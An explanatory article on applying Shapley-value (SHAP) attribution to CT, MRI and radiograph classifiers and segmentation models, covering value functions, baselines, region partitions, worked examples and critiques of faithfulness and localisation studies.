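# Shapley-value attribution for medical image classifiers: how it is applied to scans and when it misleads

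## What a Shapley explanation of a scan computes

Shapley-value attribution explains an image classifier's output by dividing the score for one image among parts of that image. A part's share is positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The rule for dividing the score comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might split it. Researchers have applied the method to chest radiographs, CT and MRI, mostly under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and they usually show the shares as a coloured map over the scan.

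Such maps are of interest because a neural network's output doesn't come with a readable reason, and some medical classifiers have learned to recognize features of a particular hospital or scanner instead of the disease. A map of contributions should expose this, but whether it does depends on several choices the analyst makes before computing it.

### The classifier's output and the scan

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of intensities and outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. For a yes-or-no finding, the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit $z$ into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2 to about 88% and −2 to about 12%. When the classes exclude one another, as with three types of brain tumour, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

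Neither number is a decision until someone sets a threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) counted a finding as flagged when its logit exceeded a threshold they had tuned at the hospital that supplied the training images. A Shapley explanation accounts for the score without using the threshold.

A CT or MRI scan is a volume, a three-dimensional array of small boxes called voxels, each holding an intensity. A modest volume with 128 voxels along each side has about 2.1 million voxels in total.

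In CT the intensities have a physical meaning. The scanner measures how strongly each bit of tissue attenuates X-rays, a quantity written $\mu$, and the Hounsfield scale expresses this relative to water and air:

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

Water measures 0 Hounsfield units and air −1000. Lung tissue measures roughly −700 to −600, fat −120 to −90, and the dense outer layer of bone +500 to +1900. Contrast agents and reconstruction settings shift these tissue values somewhat, but the values for water and air are the same across scanners.

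MRI has no such scale, except in some quantitative acquisitions such as diffusion maps. The brightness of a voxel in an ordinary T1-weighted or T2-weighted image depends on the scanner's hardware and settings as well as on the tissue, as *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* explains, and it can change even within one machine. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* shows a similar anatomical slice from two patients, taken on the same scanner, whose intensities do not match at all.

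Researchers therefore normalise MRI scans before training on them, but they have no standard method. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer*, tested several methods on scans from 1,833 patients and favoured the z-score, which subtracts the mean intensity inside the organ and divides by the standard deviation. It made the intensity distributions equivalent across every site, vendor and field strength they compared. Part of this result is guaranteed, because z-scoring gives every organ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and those were the quantities they tested. The z-score also did best when they checked texture and other derived features, which is better evidence.

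The intensity scale matters for attribution because the method replaces parts of the scan with other values. In CT, filling a region with air has a definite meaning, which is setting it to −1000 HU. In MRI, filling a region with zeros makes it black before normalisation but gives it the average organ brightness after z-scoring.

### Turning a classifier into a game

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a number to every possible group of them, such as the profit a firm would make if only those employees came to work. A classifier does not come in that form. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress that applying Shapley values to a model first requires defining a game based on it and, above all, specifying what it means for part of the input to be absent. A convolutional network expects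 a full array of numbers, so a lung cannot simply be left out of the scan.

For a scan the construction goes as follows. The analyst picks the class to explain, say "malignant nodule", and cuts the volume into regions. A region is whatever group of voxels, slices or channels acts as one player; it may be a cube, a patch of similar tissue or a whole lobe. The analyst then chooses a baseline, which is the content that goes in place of a removed region. Air is one candidate and an average intensity another, and the choice is contentious enough to need a discussion of its own. A coalition is a subset of the regions left intact while the baseline fills all the others. For each coalition $S$ the analyst assembles this partly replaced scan, runs the classifier on it and writes down the score. That rule is the value function:

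$$v(S) = f_c\big(x_S,\; b_{N \setminus S}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions, $f_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, $x_S$ is the original content of the regions in $S$, and $b_{N \setminus S}$ is the baseline content of the remaining regions. The value $v(N)$ is the score of the unaltered scan, and $v(\varnothing)$, called the base score, is the score when baseline content replaces every region.

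The classifier stays the same and runs repeatedly on altered copies of one patient's scan. With three regions there are eight possible copies, and with twenty there are 1,048,576, so for most real scans the analyst has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose the regions start out replaced and the analyst restores them one at a time. Each restoration moves the score up or down, and the size of the move is that region's marginal contribution. The trouble is that the move can depend on what is already there. Shapley's solution is to go through every possible order and average. Written out for $n$ regions:

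$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of region $i$ when the regions in $S$ are already in place. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. The result, $\phi_i$, is the region's Shapley value.

Take an invented chest CT with three regions: a nodule in the left lung (A), a nodule in the right lung (B) and a calcified scar (C). The classifier outputs a logit for "malignant". Its scores for the eight coalitions are

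- $v(\varnothing) = 0$
- $v(A) = 2$, $v(B) = 2$, $v(C) = -1$
- $v(AB) = 3$, $v(AC) = 1$, $v(BC) = 1$
- $v(ABC) = 2$

Three regions can be restored in six orders. In the order A, B, C, restoring A raises the score from 0 to 2, restoring B raises it from 2 to 3, and restoring C lowers it from 3 to 2. The other five orders work the same way.

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
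| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **−1** |

The formula gives the same answer in fewer steps. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for B alone and C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together, so A's Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = 1.5$.

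The scar lowers the score by 1 whenever it appears. Each nodule raises the score by 2 if it comes before the other nodule and by 1 if it comes after, because their effects overlap. Each nodule's average of 1.5 does not show that overlap, but separate methods measure such interactions.

The three values sum to 2, which is the score of the intact scan. That is a coincidence of the base score being zero. What the values always add up to is the score *minus the base score*:

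$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

If all eight scores in the example were 3 lower, the base score would be −3 and the intact scan would score −1, so the probability of malignancy would fall from 88% to 27%. Every marginal contribution would stay the same, so the Shapley values would still be 1.5, 1.5 and −1. The two maps would be identical, although the first patient would probably go on to a biopsy and the second might go home. A Shapley map accounts only for the difference between the scan's score and the score of the same scan with everything replaced, so readers cannot tell how high the scan's score was without the base score.

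### Why this way of splitting

There are many other ways to divide a score. The argument for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that satisfies a particular set of four properties.

*Efficiency* is the sum just described: the values account for the whole difference between the score and the base score, with nothing left over.

*Symmetry* means that two regions get the same value if they make the same difference to every coalition. Nodules A and B do, and each gets 1.5.

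Under the *null player* property, a region gets an attribution of zero if restoring it never changes the score. For example, a patch of air outside the patient gets zero if the classifier's score does not depend on it.

*Linearity* means that when scores are added or multiplied by constants, their Shapley values combine in the same way. If a hospital averages the logits of five networks, the Shapley values for the average are the averages of the five sets of values. Probability is a nonlinear function of the logit, so applying the formula for $p$ to each of the logit's Shapley values does not give the Shapley values for the probability.

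Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. He wanted to determine in advance what taking part in a game is worth to a player, and showed that three axioms determine the answer uniquely. Later textbooks made the null-player property a separate axiom. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) applied the description by random orders, which is easier to use, to small markets. In one of them, traders each own a single glove, and only a pair can be sold, for a dollar. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and each of the others about 17. A right glove adds value only if it arrives after the left glove and before the other right one. Regions of a scan can be related in the same way, and the arithmetic is the same.

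Several groups applied the idea to statistical models. One early method, Shapley regression values, measured a variable's effect by retraining the model with and without it for every subset of the other variables, which is infeasible for a large network. Later methods kept the trained model and replaced the removed variables with values sampled from other cases. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor of SHAP, proposed "expectation Shapley" values as a common framework for such methods.

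The widely adopted version comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods all approximate a model by a sum of one term per feature. They proved that Shapley values give the only explanation of this form that matches the model's output exactly, gives no credit to absent features, and never lowers a feature's credit when the model changes to depend on it more. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which made it practical to estimate these values for any kind of model. For images, their framework followed LIME, an earlier method that groups pixels into patches and replaces a missing patch with the average of its neighbours.

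The uniqueness theorem determines how to split the score only once someone has fixed the value function, though it is often taken to prove more. It doesn't help choose the regions or the baseline, and a different baseline defines a different game with its own unique solution. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a coalition as the model's average output given the known features, which makes the base score an average prediction. A radiology group that fills regions with air has a different base score and will get different numbers under the same name. Chen and colleagues counted 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley explanations and traced the variety to just two choices, how to remove a feature and how to estimate the result.

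### How gradient maps and Grad-CAM differ

Most heatmaps in the medical literature come from methods not based on Shapley values. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of volumetric scans. They found Grad-CAM or a close variant in 21 of the studies and SHAP-based methods in two.

The simplest alternative is a gradient map, which records how much the class score would change if each voxel became very slightly brighter. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. But if a large tumour has already pushed the score to a plateau, the gradient at its voxels is close to zero, even though removing the tumour would lower the score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline scan to the real one. Its values, like Shapley values, sum to the difference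 between the two scans' scores.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where the scan has become a stack of small feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative results to zero and stretches the result back to the size of the scan. For CT and MRI, the resulting map is coarse. Bhati and colleagues calculate that four pooling stages shrink a cube 128 voxels on each side to an 8 × 8 × 8 grid, so each point of the map covers 4,096 voxels, or about 4 cubic centimetres at one-millimetre resolution. That is too coarse to show a small nodule or a multiple sclerosis plaque. Grad-CAM also loses evidence against the class when it discards negative values, so the calcified scar in the example above would tend to come out blank, just like tissue that made no difference.

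Shapley values show whether each part of a scan raises or lowers the classifier's score, and they are measured in units of that score. Computing them takes a very large number of model runs and relies on altered scans that may be unlike any in the training data.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Suppose a classifier recognises brain tumours by a small mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of its images, because the hospital that treated most of the tumour patients used that scanner. A correct heatmap would highlight the corner, although this would look absurd. If the heatmap highlighted the tumour instead, it would be wrong about the classifier, even though it would please a radiologist and overlap closely with the tumour's outline.

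The example distinguishes three properties that people often confuse when they call a map good. Faithfulness is how closely the map matches what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how right the map looks to a human expert, regardless of what the model does. Localisation is the measured overlap between the map and a lesion or organ that an expert has outlined. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines faithfulness strictly, requiring the map to pick out every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

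Some maps are faithful to the model but make no clinical sense. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses maps of chest images that highlighted the edges of the image and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The model did rely on these features, but that reliance failed on images from other sources. The maps displayed the markers just as they displayed lung opacities, so it took someone who knew how radiologists read a film to recognize that the markers were spurious.

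Localisation can improve without faithfulness improving. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort 3,064 brain MRI slices into three tumour types, with and without an extra training objective that made its Grad-CAM maps more consistent. The extra objective raised the share of slices where the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. But in three tests that removed or restored parts of the image in order of importance, the new model did better on one, worse on another, and tied on the third. Both models were more than 94% accurate on pituitary tumours, yet the brightest point fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, so the low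 overlap may accurately reflect a model that uses that information. It may also be a failing of Grad-CAM, and Akter and colleagues rightly don't choose between the two explanations.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map's plausibility tells a reader when to trust a prediction. They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest rather than the background, then checked whether true positives had more concentrated maps than false positives, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Grad-CAM maps of their convolutional network scored 0.484 at the training hospital. SHAP maps, on a smaller sample, scored 0.454 there and 0.556 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's margin over the decision threshold did better, scoring 0.646 at the training hospital and 0.685 in Hanoi. These results weaken the case for trusting a prediction because its map looks sensible, although concentration on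 the chest is a fairly crude measure of plausibility, since a map can fall entirely on the chest and still miss the lesion. The results also don't show that the maps are unfaithful, because a classifier can rely on the right tissue and still misclassify it.

Studies in this literature use terms loosely, so readers have to check what each one measured. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for instance, describes plausibility as agreement with medical knowledge but computes it from overlap with the lesion, which is localisation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) keeps the terms separate and reports that the training objectives that most improved a model's behaviour did not always make its explanations look better.

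An implausible map can still be useful as a warning. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) applied Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP to melanoma classifiers and found that one of them gave weight to the dark corners of the photographs. Under the rule the paper proposes, a map that highlights something irrelevant is grounds for ignoring the prediction, but a map that highlights the lesion does not show that the model learned anything clinically meaningful.

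Exact Shapley values can still mislead. They account for every coalition score exactly, but those scores come from a value function that the analyst built. If one of the analyst's regions contains both the scanner's mark and the tumour, that region gets all the credit, and the map highlights the tumour even if the classifier relied on the mark.

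## Choosing the score to explain and the regions to compare

Before running the classifier on any altered scan, the analyst has to choose which score to explain and how to divide the scan into regions, and both choices change the attribution map.

### Which class, and on what scale

A classifier with several classes produces several scores, and each score has its own Shapley values. The same patch of tissue may raise the score for a pituitary tumour and lower the score for a glioma, so a map means little unless the reader knows which class it explains. That class also has to stay the same across all masked versions of the image. Masking half a brain may well change the predicted class, and an analyst who then switched to the new class's score would be subtracting scores for different classes. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines a coalition's value as the logit of one target class,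 whatever label the model gives the masked image.

The class to explain is usually the one the model predicted. When the prediction is wrong, it can be more useful to explain the correct class, because its map shows which regions lowered that class's score. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) explain the correct class and use its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the score.

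For a yes-or-no finding, the log-odds and the logit are the same number, but with three or more classes they differ. Suppose a model distinguishes three tumour types and a region raises all three logits by 2. The region gets a value of +2 for each type on the logit scale, but zero on the probability and log-odds scales, because the softmax probabilities don't change. Unlike a single logit, the log-odds measure support for a class relative to its rivals, which matters when the question is why the model chose glioma over meningioma.

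Probabilities have the drawback of flattening out near 0 and 1. A region that moves the logit from 5 to 7 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%, so it looks unimportant. In the invented chest CT, each nodule kept its logit value of 1.5 and the scar kept its value of −1 when every score dropped by 3. On the probability scale, each nodule gets 0.27 and the scar gets −0.15 for the original patient, but 0.18 and −0.14 for the patient whose scores are all 3 lower. In the second patient, the scar looks nearly as important as a nodule, although its logit value is the same in both.

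Logits are therefore better for comparing evidence between patients. Probabilities suit a reader who wants to know how much a region changed the reported risk. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025), for example, uses the probability of a correct classification as the score for ordinary images.

### Getting one number out of a segmentation model

Several of the most detailed studies of 3D scans explain segmentation models, which label every voxel instead of the scan as a whole. With 17 possible labels, such a model produces more than two billion logits for a volume with 512 voxels along each side, but the Shapley formula requires a single number.

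In *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) pick one class, such as the aorta, and add up its logits over the voxels that the model assigns to it. This is simple but loses some information. A region that raises the logits at one end of the aorta and lowers them at the other can get a value near zero. The sum also leaves out tissue outside the aorta's original outline, so if the model labels half the heart as aorta on a masked scan, the sum doesn't reflect it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues acknowledge that another way of combining the logits might work better.

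The alternative is to compare the model's outline with a reference outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 if the outlines coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. If an expert drew the reference, the Shapley values show which regions help the model to be right. The reference can also be the model's own outline on the intact scan, which is the only option for a new patient whom no expert has annotated. The Shapley values then show which regions support the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

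### What different regions can show

Treating each voxel as a player would give the finest map, but even a modest volume has about 2.1 million voxels, which makes it hard to sample enough coalitions. A single voxel would also usually have a tiny effect on the score, because its neighbours carry almost the same information. In practice, voxel-level maps come from gradients.

Cubes are the easiest regions to make because they require no knowledge of anatomy. They also cover the whole scan, including the corners where a scanner might leave a mark. But their boundaries don't follow anatomy, so one cube may contain half a tumour, a rib and some air, and its Shapley value doesn't separate their contributions.

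Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a chest CT segmentation model, once with about 64 cubes, each 128 voxels wide, and once with 17 anatomical regions taken from the model's own segmentation. At their voxel spacing of 1.5 millimetres, each cube would be 19 centimetres wide, large enough to hold most of a lung. To measure faithfulness, they correlated the attributions with the drop in score when they removed sets of voxels. On 32 public scans, the average correlation was 0.04 for cubes, 0.16 for anatomical regions and 0.38 for a plain gradient map. On 127 private scans, the corresponding figures were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.41. Explaining a public scan took 71 minutes with cubes, 14 minutes with anatomical regions and 12 seconds with gradients.

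The anatomical regions did better than the cubes with a fifth of the computation, but both did badly. They may have done worse than the gradient map partly because the test removes sets of voxels, whereas KernelSHAP measures the effect of whole regions, and a map that gives an entire lung one value can't show which voxels inside it matter.

Supervoxels are small groups of neighbouring voxels. Some algorithms group voxels of similar brightness, so the borders tend to follow visible edges, and others use a regular grid. An analyst can make supervoxels small enough to separate a nodule from the vessel beside it, but with a few hundred of them the Shapley values must be estimated by sampling, and individual supervoxels have no anatomical names. In two dimensions the equivalent patches are called superpixels, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes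 a broader move from raw pixels to meaningful units, such as objects outlined by a segmentation model.

Using slices as the regions shows how far up or down the body the evidence lies, but it can't separate left from right or a lesion from the healthy tissue beside it. A lesion also spans several slices, so removing one may change the score little while the others remain.

An atlas is a standard map of named areas, which software fits to each patient's scan. Because "left hippocampus" means the same area in every patient, researchers can average the values over a group. The fit can fail where disease has distorted the anatomy, for example where a tumour has pushed an area aside. Atlas areas also don't follow the borders of lesions, so a small stroke inside a large area gets no value of its own.

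Organ outlines come from the patient's own scan and give a short list that a clinician can read, such as "liver, spleen, left kidney", but they don't show where in the liver the evidence was. Lesions are the most clinically direct choice, and nodules are natural players for a lung-cancer model. But someone has to find and outline them first, and the analysis will miss a model's reliance on anything that wasn't outlined. Anything the analyst leaves out of the list of players stays intact in every coalition, so its effect becomes part of the base score.

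### The same model with different regions

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 6 when regions A, B and C are all intact, and 0 otherwise. If the analyst restores the regions one at a time, the last one restored gets all 6 points. Each region comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each averages 2 points over all orders.

Now the analyst merges A and B into one region. Each of the two players comes last in half the orderings, so each gets 3. C's value has risen from 2 to 3, and the combined value of A and B has fallen from 4 to 3, although the scan and the model have not changed. The shift can be larger with more regions. If the score of 6 requires all ten regions and the analyst merges nine of them, the tenth region's value rises from 0.6 to 3.

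Zheng and colleagues call it a conflict of attributions when a merged group's value differs from the sum of its members' values. They trace the conflict to interactions, the parts of a joint effect that separate effects do not account for. They prove that a Shapley value is what a player receives when every interaction is divided equally among the players involved. In the example, the 6 points are a single interaction, which is divided among three players before the merger and two after it.

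The same theorem shows when merging regions changes the attributions. If an interaction involves $k$ of the merged regions and $m$ others, the merged regions together receive $k/(k+m)$ of it before merging and $1/(1+m)$ after. These shares differ only if the interaction involves at least two of the merged regions and at least one other. In the invented chest CT, the two nodules overlap only with each other, so merging them gives a region worth 3, the sum of their separate values, and the scar stays at −1.

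Zheng and colleagues also propose a different way to value a group, which still counts its original members. A and B together would then get two thirds of the 6 points, or 4, which agrees with 2 + 2. Under their definition, a conflict arises only from interactions that involve only some of a group's members, and these are a sign that the model does not use the group as a unit.

They turned this into measures of how well a group holds together, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks trained on 20 artificial functions with known interactions, one measure averaged 0.95 for groups the function always used whole and 0.01 for groups it always split. On film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74 in one language model, and "rivaling blair", which cuts the title *Blair Witch* in two, scored 0.43.

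A test like this would help an analyst decide whether a lobe or an organ is a sensible region for a given model, but the experiments covered text, small images and the game of Go. The test also requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, which meant 1,024 runs for the ten words selected from each review. This is feasible for nine organs but not for 300 supervoxels.

No theory determines the correct partition, and a region's Shapley value depends on the other regions it is compared with. A sensible precaution is to compute the map with two different partitions and trust the findings that appear in both. Hierarchical partitions save computing time, but their Shapley values also depend on how the image is divided.

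### Organs and supervoxels on whole-body CT

In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) look most closely at how regions and scores change an explanation. Their model is a segmentation network, so the results apply only partly to classifiers. They used whole-body CT scans of 40 patients with blood cancers who were receiving radiotherapy to the bone marrow and lymphoid tissue. They trained the network on 32 scans to outline the lymph nodes and spleen, and computed explanations for the other eight.

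For each explanation, an expert selects a piece of the network's output. The method draws a box around it and enlarges the box to take in all the tissue that could influence the network there. Everything outside the larger box stays untouched, and inside it the method fills removed regions with air. Brioso and colleagues compared three ways of cutting up the box:

- *Full organs.* Each organ outlined by TotalSegmentator, a public segmentation tool, is one region. There are about nine per box.
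- *Regular supervoxels.* The centres lie on a lattice like that of stacked cannonballs, and each voxel joins the nearest centre. The spacing is in millimetres, so the cells are about equally wide in every direction even though the voxels are 5 millimetres deep and 1.17 wide.
- *Hybrid supervoxels.* These start from the same cells but split wherever an organ boundary passes through, so no region mixes liver with lung.

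The regular and hybrid partitions typically had several hundred regions.

They also compared four scores, all of which use the network's output on the intact scan as the reference. The true-positive score is the average target logit over voxels the network labels as target both before and after masking. The false-positive score is the negative of the average target logit over voxels it labels as target only after masking. The other two are the Dice coefficient and a "soft Dice" score, which rewards logits inside the original outline and penalises them outside it.

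By these formulas, soft Dice is the sum of the true-positive and false-positive scores. Because Shapley values are linear, each soft Dice value is the sum of the corresponding values for those two scores, so the soft Dice map adds no independent evidence. In the patient whose maps the paper shows, the true-positive, Dice and soft Dice maps looked much alike, while the false-positive map was roughly their inverse.

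A "false positive" here is an area that the network labels on a partly masked scan but not on the intact one. A piece of bowel that it wrongly outlined on the intact scan therefore counts as correct, and the intact scan's own false-positive score is always zero. The values show which regions cause or prevent these extra labels on partly masked scans. The network's errors on real scans may or may not arise in a similar way.

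#### Running times

The network processes a scan in overlapping patches and blends the results, so evaluating a coalition normally requires running it on every patch in the box. To reduce this work, Brioso and colleagues ran the network once on the intact box and cached its output for each patch. For each coalition, they reran the network only on patches that contained masked voxels and used the cached output for the rest.

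| Regions | Coalitions | Patches reused | Seconds per coalition | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full organs | 1,000 | 32% | 3.58 | 1 h 2 min |
| Regular supervoxels | 2,000 | 15% | 4.41 | 2 h 32 min |
| Hybrid supervoxels | 2,000 | 30% | 3.57 | 2 h 3 min |

The saving is modest because a patch must be rerun if even one of its voxels is masked. Regular supervoxels fill the whole box, so few patches can skip the rerun, whereas the organ and hybrid partitions leave the tissue between organs unmasked. This kind of caching requires a model that processes patches separately, so it does not help with a classifier that processes the whole volume at once.

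They increased the number of coalitions they ran until the estimates settled. The nine organ regions have only $2^9 = 512$ coalitions, so running each one once would have given exact Shapley values in about half an hour, instead of estimates in an hour.

#### Which regions did best

Brioso and colleagues judged the maps with deletion tests, which remove regions in order of attributed importance and track the score. The table gives two results, both based on scores rescaled so that 1 is the intact scan's score and 0 is the score with every region removed. "Drop" is the average fall in score when the most important regions are removed first. "Gap" is the average difference in score between removing the least important regions first and removing the most important first. Higher is better for both.

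| Score explained | Drop: organs | Drop: regular | Drop: hybrid | Gap: organs | Gap: regular | Gap: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| False positive | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Dice | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Soft Dice | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Regular supervoxels do best on three of the four scores, mostly because some of them contain the lymph nodes that the network is supposed to outline. When those supervoxels are filled with air, there is nothing left to outline, so the score collapses at once. An average drop of 0.99 means that it was close to its minimum for nearly the whole test. We learn very little from a map that confirms that a network needs lymph nodes in the scan to segment them.

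Removing the organ regions mostly leaves the target in place. Before rescaling, it lowered the Dice coefficient by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.99 for regular supervoxels. Together with the rescaled figure of 0.77, the 0.20 drop implies that the network kept roughly three quarters of its overlap even with every organ removed. The organ maps therefore describe the influence of surrounding anatomy, which is different from what the regular supervoxel maps describe. Brioso and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the partitions by these numbers is not entirely fair.

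Finding that the lesion matters would be more informative for a classifier, because a classifier can reach the right answer without using the lesion. Comparing partitions by their deletion scores would still be unfair, because deleting a single region that contains a whole tumour produces a steeper first drop than deleting one of four regions that each contain a quarter of it, even if both maps are equally faithful.

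Hybrid supervoxels scored best on the false-positive score, and Brioso and colleagues suggest that they are good at locating the tissue behind stray labels. The evidence for this is weak. Before rescaling, the hybrid regions ranked last, with the smallest drop and the smallest gap of the three partitions. The rescaling divides by the score with every region removed, which differs between partitions, and this difference is enough to move the hybrid regions from last to first. The study also used only eight scans, and no clinicians judged whether the maps were useful.

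Organs work well as regions for questions about context, and there are few enough of them to compute exact Shapley values. Hybrid supervoxels take an extra hour, which is worthwhile if the reader needs to know which part of an organ mattered. In the study's false-positive maps, parts of the same organ sometimes had attributions with opposite signs, and a single value for the whole organ would have averaged out these differences.

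### MRI contrasts as players

An MRI examination usually includes several volumes of the same anatomy, called contrasts, which show different properties of the tissue. Brain-tumour datasets typically have four: a plain T1-weighted volume, a T1-weighted volume taken after a contrast agent is injected, a T2-weighted volume, and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain. An analyst can treat each contrast as one player. Four players have only 16 coalitions, so exact Shapley values take little computation. The results are in terms that radiologists use, but they don't show which locations in the scan affected the score.

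A region map can't show which MRI contrast a classifier relied on if all the contrasts share the same regions. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) studied a 3D classifier that sorted gliomas into lower and high grade with about 88% accuracy. The study's version of KernelSHAP removed each region from all four contrasts at once, so every contrast got the same heatmap. A neurosurgeon in the user study reported spending 90% of the reading time on the contrast-enhanced T1 volume, but the heatmap couldn't show whether the classifier also relied on it. Giving each contrast its own regions would show this, but it quadruples the number of players.

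Jin and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each contrast to find out which ones mattered, setting absent contrasts to zero. Their score was the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set, so each value measures how much a contrast contributed to that accuracy, not to the output for any one patient.

Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Here Comes the Explanation*, applied the idea to segmentation, patient by patient. They used 1,351 patients with gliomas, meningiomas or brain metastases, and four network designs, each trained five times on different splits of the data. The score, averaged over three parts of the tumour, was either the Dice coefficient between the network's outline and the expert's or a distance between them in millimetres. Because a smaller distance is better, a helpful contrast gets a negative value on the distance score. Computing the values took one to two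 minutes per patient for each trained network.

The four designs were almost equally accurate, with average Dice coefficients between 0.78 and 0.79, but they used the contrasts differently. The contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR volumes generally had the highest Shapley values, which fits their clinical use for showing active tumour and swelling. The plain T1 volume had a higher value for Swin-UNETR, a transformer-based design, than for the older U-Net. That difference was between 0.14 and 0.16 in two of the five splits but only 0.02 to 0.03 in another, so retraining the same design on slightly different patients changes the result considerably.

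Ren and colleagues found that the average values differed significantly between the five splits for every combination of network, contrast and score. With about 270 patients in each split, even small differences would be statistically significant, so this does not show that the explanations varied enough to matter clinically. But it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that Swin-UNETR learns the same thing from every split. That conclusion is based on one contrast, for which four of the ten pairs of splits did not differ at the 1% level. Three of those four did differ at the more usual 5% level.

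One patient illustrates what a performance score measures. Swin-UNETR outlined this tumour much better than U-Net, and the contrasts had these values for the Dice coefficient:

| Contrast | U-Net | Swin-UNETR |
|---|---|---|
| T1 with contrast agent | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Plain T1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| FLAIR | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| T2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Ren and colleagues blame U-Net's failure on its dependence on FLAIR and the contrast-enhanced T1 volume. The table alone can't establish this, since U-Net's largest value is for plain T1. The value of 0.01 for the contrast-enhanced volume means the volume barely improved the outline overall. It could have had no effect on the network's output, or changed it a great deal, improving the outline in some places and worsening it in others. An analyst who wants to know what a network relies on should explain its output, and use accuracy or Dice to decide which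 inputs are worth acquiring.

Ren and colleagues do not say what they substitute for a missing contrast. This omission matters for MRI because what a zero means depends on how the images were normalised.

### SHAP on regional averages

Some neuroimaging papers include a SHAP chart of brain areas that has little to do with the network they describe. The researchers average the intensity in each area of an atlas, put the averages in a table with one row per patient, train a second model on it and run SHAP on that second model.

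For example, the main model in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging* (Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues, 2026) is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on grey-matter maps from a set of 818 people ranging from healthy to having Alzheimer's disease. For the SHAP analysis, they averaged the intensity in each of the 116 areas of a standard atlas. They then trained a separate random forest, a model made of many decision trees, for each diagnosis to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from those averages.

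The resulting values explain the forests rather than the autoencoder, which was never rerun on scans with an area such as the hippocampus removed. An area can get a high value because its average rises and falls with the error across patients, even if the autoencoder reconstructs that area perfectly. Even a forest that predicted the error perfectly could rely on the wrong areas, because neighbouring areas tend to shrink together in Alzheimer's disease and the forest can use any of them. The averages also discard information about shape and texture within each area.

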